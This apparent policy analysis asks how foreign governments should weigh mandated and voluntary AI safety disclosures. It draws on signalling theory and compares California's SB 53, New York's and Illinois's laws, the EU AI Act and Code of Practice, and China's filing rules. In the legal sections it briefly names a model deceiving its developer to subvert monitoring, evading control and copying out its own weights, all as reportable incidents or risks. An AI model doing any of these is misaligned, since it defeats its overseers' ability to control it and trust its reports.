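# Mandated and voluntary AI safety disclosures as evidence for foreign governments

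## How a company's safety disclosure becomes evidence for another government

In an AI safety disclosure, a developer describes how dangerous its AI model could be and what it is doing about the danger. Some developers publish disclosures by choice. Many also publish or file them because they are required to by laws such as California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act or China's algorithm filing rules. Legislators wrote those laws mostly for their own regulators and citizens, but foreign governments also read the disclosures and often have little other evidence. It isn't obvious whether they should put more trust in what a company had to disclose or in what it volunteered.

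An official in London in September 2026 could read Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, in which the American developer of the Claude models assesses Mythos 5 and other systems. One heading reads "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Other headings cover redactions and limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. The official could not easily check any of this. On September 9, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Ruberry (2026) reported the same in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

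She wants to learn how capable the model is, whether the developer has it under control, whether there has been an accident, and whether the US government is using the model to gain a military advantage. Anthropic wrote much of the report around the second question, which it cannot answer without discussing the first. A company is a poor source on the last question, but officials abroad have reasons to ask it. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos, after US bars* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1, but the episode showed how directly the US government can intervene in a developer's business.

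Patell and Guest (2026) add two more reasons in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals while building very powerful AI. The US government has made military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also believe that companies and the state are close even where their ties are weak. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which Chinese military researchers consistently connected with American state power.

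### Duties, choices and whose law applies

Mandated disclosure is information a developer must publish or file by law, with a penalty for failing to. Voluntary disclosure is information a developer publishes or shares without a legal duty, including anything it adds beyond a legal minimum. One document often contains both. For example, a model report describes one model's risks, tests and safeguards, and developers often publish it as a "system card". It may answer a statutory list of questions and also include much more, and a foreign reader who doesn't know the statute can't tell which parts the law required.

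A developer's home state is the one whose law and regulators govern it where it is based. For Anthropic, that is the United States and, within it, California. Other states can impose a host-market mandate, which is a disclosure duty that foreign developers must meet to sell in that state's market. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies in this way. Britain's institute had no comparable duty to invoke and tested Anthropic's models because the company allowed it to.

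### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats faced a version of this problem in the Cold War and responded with confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually short of a treaty, that states take to reduce each other's uncertainty about their capabilities or intentions. *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) contains a well-known early set. It was concluded by 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, at the end of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. They undertook, on an expressly voluntary basis, to notify one another of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A large exercise near a border looks much like the start of an invasion, so advance notice gives a neighbour less cause to panic. The neighbour can also check whether the forces leave afterwards, because tanks are hard to hide.

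In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on applying confidence-building measures to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) collected the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Their Cold War precedents include both voluntary and compulsory measures. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for instance, required exchanges of data on troop movements. For AI they proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, watermarks, table-top exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and joint red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

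The proceedings predate SB 53 by two years, so an American developer that published a system card in 2023 did so voluntarily. But the workshop's reasoning about system cards still holds. A foreign reader can learn from a card what a model can do without having access to the model, and the developer need not reveal research details that would help a rival copy it. However, the cards are hard to verify. Developers often described the base model, before the further training that makes a model safer for public use, while outsiders usually got only the finished product and so could not rerun the tests. Shoker and colleagues added that adversaries may have several reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their base models can do, and recommended backing up the cards with joint red teaming. Britain's institute had something close to that with Anthropic. The events of September 2026 suggest how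 easily a developer under no duty can leave a tester out of the next round.

They also distinguished domestic AI regulation, which governs how companies deal with consumers, from confidence-building measures, which deal with risks between states. Disclosure laws don't fit neatly into either category, because a legislature may have meant to protect local users, while a foreign ministry reads the filings for signs of a threat.

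### Cheap talk and the likelihood ratio

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. A company's assurance that its model poses an acceptable risk is close to cheap talk if nobody can punish the company for getting it wrong. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, and that they become informative only when the companies that make them reliably behave better than the companies that don't. She asks how "fakeable" any signal is, meaning how easy it would be to send without doing what it stands for.

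Cheap talk can still carry some information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces this research to Crawford and Sobel, who showed that communication can be more precise when the interests of sender and receiver are closer. So a company might be believable on one subject and not on another. Anthropic and the British government both want to keep criminals away from a dangerous model, so the government would have reason to take seriously a plain warning from Anthropic about an attempted theft. Their interests diverge on whether the model is safe enough to sell.

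The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a statement is from a careful developer than from a careless one. Suppose the official in London thinks a given developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that nine in ten careful developers would report that their model's risk is acceptable. If nine in ten careless developers would report the same, the ratio is 1, and the report leaves her estimate at 50%. If something deters most careless developers, so that only three in ten make the claim, the ratio is 3. Her even odds become three to one, and she should be 75% confident that the developer is careful. These figures are made up, but the method of multiplying the starting odds by the ratio is general. Two governments can also read the same document and reasonably disagree, because an official who starts at 20% reaches only about 43% on the same evidence.

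### What would deter a careless developer

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because a careless developer would lose too much by copying it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) places that loss on a hypothetical dishonest sender, so an honest sender need not suffer. A developer that gives a foreign institute a month with its model loses little if the model is sound, and possibly a great deal if it isn't.

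Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by creating a situation where domestic audiences will punish them if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs, by paying up front for something like a troop mobilisation. AI developers can do both. A safety framework is a document that sets out how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing one ties the company's hands if customers, staff or courts would punish it for ignoring the document. The company sinks costs when it pays for months of outside testing.

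A disclosure law with penalties ties a company's hands in this sense. But a foreign government has to rely on an audience in the company's home country to punish misleading disclosures. Patell and Guest doubt that US voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a rival power, especially if the country gained from it. A regulator might likewise excuse a filing that misled only foreigners.

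The official in London is asking whether she can relax, whereas Fearon's leaders may be trying to convince an opponent that they will fight. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is therefore a better guide to her question. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applies it to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. A developer might do the equivalent by publishing its own near-misses. Competitors and journalists will use them against it, and a careless company with worse incidents to hide would be less inclined to take that risk.

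Yoder thinks reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, and his reasons largely apply to AI. Signals of good intent often expose even an honest sender to harm, so honest senders hold back, and dishonest ones can then copy their silence. Receivers also struggle to tell which concern prompted the signal. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) builds a game-theoretic model of that episode. In the model, a verified warning confirms a hazard but also gives some indication of how advanced the developer is, and a rival may speed up in response. That hurts the most advanced laboratories most, so they withhold warnings more often. A foreign government that reads only voluntary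 warnings therefore sees too few from the developers it has most reason to worry about. This result depends on assumed payoffs, and there is no data yet on how often it happens.

### When the sender is gaining power

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the hardest version of the problem, in which a state may soon hold AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival and wants them to believe it won't use the AI that way. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's conduct under today's constraints reveals little about how it will act once those constraints are gone. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so a signal that was true when sent may not stay true.

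Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will accept the same costs and wait. Public promises are somewhat more credible, but only if the state would lose more by breaking them than it would gain from dominance. The authors see more promise in costs that the state recovers by behaving well, such as housing a large stock of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control, but they concede that such schemes are far outside current policy.

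Most disclosures concern matters less serious than national survival, so only some of the pessimism applies to them. Companies change their minds too. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists revised thresholds for two of the dangers it tracks, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Patell and Guest point out that a rival seeking a guarantee must believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. A report on one model can help only with the first claim.

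Partial reassurance may still matter a lot. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever it believed about the other, so no disclosure about intentions could change its choice. If Katzke and Futerman are right, raising an official's confidence in another state's restraint from 50% to 75% could change what her government does.

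### From the test result to the foreign reader

Information from a developer's safety tests can be lost at several stages before a foreign government uses it to make a judgement. Legislators decide which facts the developer must disclose, and may leave out the ones a foreign government cares about most, such as military use. The developer's managers decide whether to disclose anything more. Penalties deter lying only in proportion to the chance that someone catches the lie. They also bring in lawyers, who may replace a frank sentence with boilerplate, wording so general that it would fit almost any company. The document then goes either to the public or into a regulator's confidential files, where a foreign official may never see it. If she has to take the regulator's word that the contents are sound, she has to judge the regulator as well as the company.

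One argument for giving mandated disclosure more weight is that it can be enforced. A careless developer may hesitate to publish a false assurance if doing so could lead to a fine or a court case. A legal duty also covers developers that would otherwise stay silent, which matters if Ding is right about which developers those are. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises research by Roseanne McManus and coauthors, who argue that domestic policy choices often build trust between rivals better than foreign policy gestures do, because they give information about a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. A law that binds a country's own AI companies may be a signal of this kind. SB 53 is an imperfect example because California passed it, while the federal government conducts foreign policy.

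Voluntary disclosure, however, can itself help distinguish careful developers from careless ones, if careless developers would avoid disclosing. When disclosure is mandatory, both kinds file, so the act of filing no longer distinguishes them, an effect economists call pooling. The reader then has only the contents to go on, and has to judge whether a careless developer would find it harder to fake those under threat of penalty than to fake candour when no law required disclosure.

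## What California, the EU and China require AI developers to disclose

The official in London may have to consult three state laws and a European one to tell which parts of an American model's documents are mandated and which are voluntary. For a Chinese model, she has to deal with a filing system that regulators have never fully described in public. These regimes differ in which developers they cover and how quickly they require information. They differ even more in how much of that information is about severe risks, her main concern.

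### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

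The revenue threshold matters a lot to foreign readers because only large developers have to publish a safety framework or summarise their risk assessments. When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it need only publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only the last two have much bearing on danger, and a developer can comply without mentioning any tests. Smaller developers must still report critical incidents, and the Act forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a well-funded start-up with little revenue could lawfully release one of the world's most capable models and disclose almost nothing about its dangers.

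The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, among other things.

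A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
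5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this actually happens;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

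The list covers much of what a foreign government would ask, but the Act sets no safety standard. It doesn't specify what level of capability counts as dangerous, how well a mitigation has to work, or which test result should stop a release. For example, two developers might test whether their models help novices make a pathogen. One might set its threshold at any measurable improvement over an internet search, and the other at a novice completing every step without an expert's help. The same model could be over the first threshold and well under the second. Both developers' frameworks could comply with SB 53, and the second developer could truthfully report that its model stayed below its threshold. Readers have to compare the thresholds before they can use the results.

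California's legislators recorded in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies have most of the expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends starting with transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

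So the Act requires large developers to have a framework but leaves most of its contents up to them. Unlike with a voluntary framework, a developer must comply with what it has written, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The official can therefore read a specific commitment in a framework as binding on the company at home, though a vague one binds it to very little.

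A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer may put all this in a system card. "Deploying" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a release to a few chosen customers appears to count, but giving an outside tester access does not. Because the developer may publish on release day, a foreign government isn't guaranteed any advance warning. The report may also state that no third parties took part in the assessments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how legislators added a duty to retain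 a third-party evaluator to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to be a good one, but a reader who has kept the old versions can compare them, see which threshold changed, and consider whether the justification explains the change. This may tell her more than the original framework did, though she may have to wait up to 30 days after the change to learn of it.

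A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

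The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also qualifies. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under the Act, even though other governments would want to know about it.

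### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a different kind of law from SB 53 but now closely resembles it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

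The amendment's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk, its ten subjects and its 30-day deadline for justifying a change. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That might produce more specific frameworks, although a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

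New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their contacts and offices. If a developer or its parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more. Foreign ministries may find the statement useful because it covers who might have influence over a company, which safety frameworks need not discuss. It must be up to date before the developer builds, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules, including rules that require extra reporting without a new statute.

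New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while the text of California's SB 53 has no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The Forum thinks the limit may help New York's law survive a constitutional challenge, since courts can strike down state laws that burden commerce between states.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same thresholds and broad list of framework subjects, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its main innovation, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report,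 the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. The auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are. Because the Act lets developers set their own safety thresholds, a developer could pass the audit with a dangerously high threshold.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force, so an official would be wrong to treat a 2026 framework as the product of three state mandates.

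Summaries can also get the substance of a law wrong. In a memo, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write that New York has a catastrophic-risk threshold of 100 people and a test of $100 million in computing costs. The amended text sets the threshold at more than 50 people and has no cost test. The discrepancy is small, but it shows why a foreign ministry should read the statute before the summaries.

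A single document can serve all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary company framework designed to align with all of them, and suggests that the industry may be moving towards the states' common standard. The federal government would prefer that states not set their own standards. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. State disclosure requirements could therefore disappear, leaving only the voluntary practice that preceded them.

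### The EU's binding duties

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act set disclosure duties for developers of general-purpose models, including American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers nearly all general-purpose models. A provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) must document the model's architecture, size, training methods, data and computing power, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities if they ask. The provider must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source providers are exempt from the duties to keep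 technical documentation and inform those companies, unless their model poses systemic risk. Very little of the required information concerns a model's dangers, such as whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

Article 55 imposes extra safety duties only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, starts at a much lower threshold, although Crowell & Moring describe 10^25 as the threshold for "general-purpose" models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold, so it may have to declare a model that it is still training.

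Article 55 then imposes four duties on the provider:

- to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, or red teaming;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to mitigating risks and then follow it, whereas the EU's Article 55 requires the developer to mitigate them. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current US state law, including large-scale manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental damage.

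But the Article gives few details on how to judge whether a systemic risk has been reduced enough. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose definitions it has little power over. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Yet providers still decide much of what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would leave providers free to choose but let outsiders see what they had chosen. The difficulty with the two pathogen thresholds in California also arises in the EU, though European officials have stronger powers to ask about it.

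### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, until the EU has harmonised technical standards. A provider that doesn't sign has the same statutory duties and must show compliance in some other way. Although signing is voluntary, the documents a signatory produces under the code are not voluntary disclosures, because they are how it has chosen to meet a legal duty.

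The Code has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above what the model has already reached. The framework also describes the mitigations each tier will require and estimates when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. This forecast, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would let a government prepare for a capability before it exists.

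The framework must also explain whether and how input from outside actors, including governments, influences the company's decisions to go ahead with a model. Of the requirements in these regimes, this one comes closest to addressing the official's question about a company's relations with its home state. It covers only influence over development, release and use, so it would not require a list of military customers.

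According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the Code also requires the framework to describe how four responsibilities are allocated within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people given these responsibilities must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a checklist for companies, which suggests that even this fairly concrete commitment needed interpreting more than a year after the Code came out.

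The signatory must give the AI Office the framework within five business days of confirming it, and review it at least once a year. It must also submit a model report, normally by the time the model reaches the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report. In the model report, the signatory must describe the model and its behavior and justify the decision to release it. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much safety margin is left, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The model report also includes evaluation results, with sample inputs and outputs, and any reports from external evaluators. The signatory must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

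If a company says honestly when its reasoning would fail, readers can check later whether it has. Suppose a company writes that its model is acceptable because it can't complete a certain stage of a cyberattack. If an outside laboratory then shows that the model can, the company's argument fails, and the official can see that without sharing the company's general view of risk. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments and results in its transparency report, so a company doesn't have to say when its reasoning would fail. The official may not be able to obtain all of the European report, because the full version goes to the AI Office and the Code asks for public summaries only in some circumstances.

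For incidents, the Code replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with fixed periods that run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

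Those deadlines are for the initial report. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If foreign spies copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, a signatory would have five days to report it to the EU but might never report it to California.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for severe risk, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese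 developers were not on the list.

A careful company could share Meta's legal objections, so refusing to sign isn't strong evidence of carelessness. But without the Code's common tiers and report headings, an official would find it harder to compare Meta's models with Google's. The Commission has also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

Signatories explained more about their practices as enforcement approached. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported at the end of July that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so companies that write documents under the Code now have to consider that the Commission can respond with questions.

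### China's three procedures

Chinese law instead applies to developers that offer the Chinese public a service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The rules have no threshold for computing power or revenue. They therefore cover a modest chatbot with a public website, but may not cover a far more capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

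The oldest procedure is algorithm filing. Regulators introduced it in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see next, and later extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider files its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous author Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the system between April and June 2024, and found that this filing was relatively easy and largely a formality.

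Filing a generative AI service is much harder than filing an algorithm. The Interim Measures of 2023, China's main rules on generative AI, refer only to the older algorithm filing, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has added a separate procedure for public-facing products. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the model before launch, and they may send the model back for further fine-tuning several times.

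The 2022 and 2023 rules both require providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", but neither specifies exactly what it involves. In summer 2023 some lawyers thought this meant a 2018 procedure for new technologies, in which public security bodies also take part, but that turned out to be temporary. Generative AI companies now attach their own assessment to the service filing, and the Cyberspace Administration then runs its own tests. A foreign reader who sees that a model has "passed a security assessment" should find out which of these the speaker means.

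The standard for the self-assessment is public. A national technical committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, known as TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 carried its approach forward. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information;
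- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of individual rights, including privacy and reputation;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in services that need them, such as medical advice.

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for every other risk. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The second bank stops a developer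 from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

These figures are more exact than anything in SB 53, but they concern different risks. Seventeen of the 31 risks involve prohibited political or social content and discrimination. The standard requires at least 850 questions on those and at least 280 on the other fourteen. No category is devoted to chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Questions on terrorism or national security could touch on such weapons or cyberattacks, but the standard doesn't require testing whether a model gives a would-be attacker dangerous technical ability. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including AI that deceives people, replicates itself or helps to make malware or weapons, but it sets no test for them.

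The regulator might run stricter tests in private, but a foreign government can't credit a Chinese developer with passing them because it can't confirm that they exist. Bit Wise found no official account of what inspectors test, though everyone the author spoke to agreed that content security was the main focus.

### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether this system only records models or decides which ones can be released to the public. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI firms now need only register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

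The difference matters a lot to a foreign reader, because a register shows only that a company submitted forms, while a licence shows that an official looked at the model and could have stopped it. Acceptance under a licence would therefore be a statement by the Chinese state as well as by the company.

Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's account of public-facing generative AI. Officials test those models before launch and can keep one offline while its developer makes changes. Part of the dispute may stem from there being two parallel filings, since Zhang's description fits the easier one, the algorithm filing, quite well. But the lawyers interviewed gave conflicting accounts, including on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward documents to Beijing, and said the procedure kept changing. The interviews are also more than two years old. The regulator was then considering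 lighter treatment for less risky models, so a service that filed in 2026 may have had an easier time.

The number of accepted filings doesn't show whether China runs a light register or a licensing system. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 190 generative AI services by August 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. A light register could produce this growth, and so could a licensing office that had become faster. The number of rejections would help, but the government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had filed successfully. The others weren't necessarily blocked. Academic institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have wanted to offer them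 to the public.

Even on the licensing view, acceptance is informative mainly about what the regulator tests. It is good evidence that a chatbot will avoid forbidden political topics in Chinese. But a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with pathogens could pass as easily as one that had spent months checking, so the likelihood ratio on that subject is close to 1. The official will probably learn more about a Chinese model's severe risks from what its developer volunteers. Zhipu AI, for example, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

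### What each regime reveals about severe risk

The table lists what developers must disclose or file as of early December 2026, whether or not a foreign government can obtain the information.

| Regime | Developers covered | Information about severe risk | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; the framework and risk summaries only above $500 million in revenue | The developer's own thresholds and mitigations; summaries of assessments and results; a narrow class of incidents | Report at deployment; changes justified within 30 days; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
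| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same, with frameworks "in detail"; also the company's main owners | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's law (in stages from January 2027) | Same thresholds | Much the same; also an annual independent audit of compliance | Incidents within 72 hours; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
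| AI Act, Article 53 (in force) | Nearly all general-purpose models on the EU market | Little directly; technical documentation gives some indication of capability | Documentation kept up to date and supplied on request |
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluations, mitigations and serious incidents, with few details fixed in the Act | Notification within two weeks of crossing the threshold; incidents without undue delay |
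| EU Code of Practice (voluntary means of compliance) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Measurable risk tiers, forecasts of capability, reasons for release and the conditions under which they would fail | Model report normally by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| China's algorithm filing (in force) | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Almost none | Within ten working days of launch |
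| China's generative AI service filing, including the security self-assessment (in force) | Public-facing generative AI services | Little; the published tests concentrate on prohibited content and discrimination | Before public launch |

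## What the disclosure duties leave out: military use, redactions and internal models

In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature said that mandatory reporting was meant to inform "the government and the public", presumably meaning its own. But a foreign ministry wants to know what the US government could do with a model, what the developer has withheld, and how far the developer's best unreleased model is ahead of the one it sells. SB 53 lets developers leave much of this undisclosed, and the European and Chinese rules have similar gaps.

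### Federal activity and federal contracts

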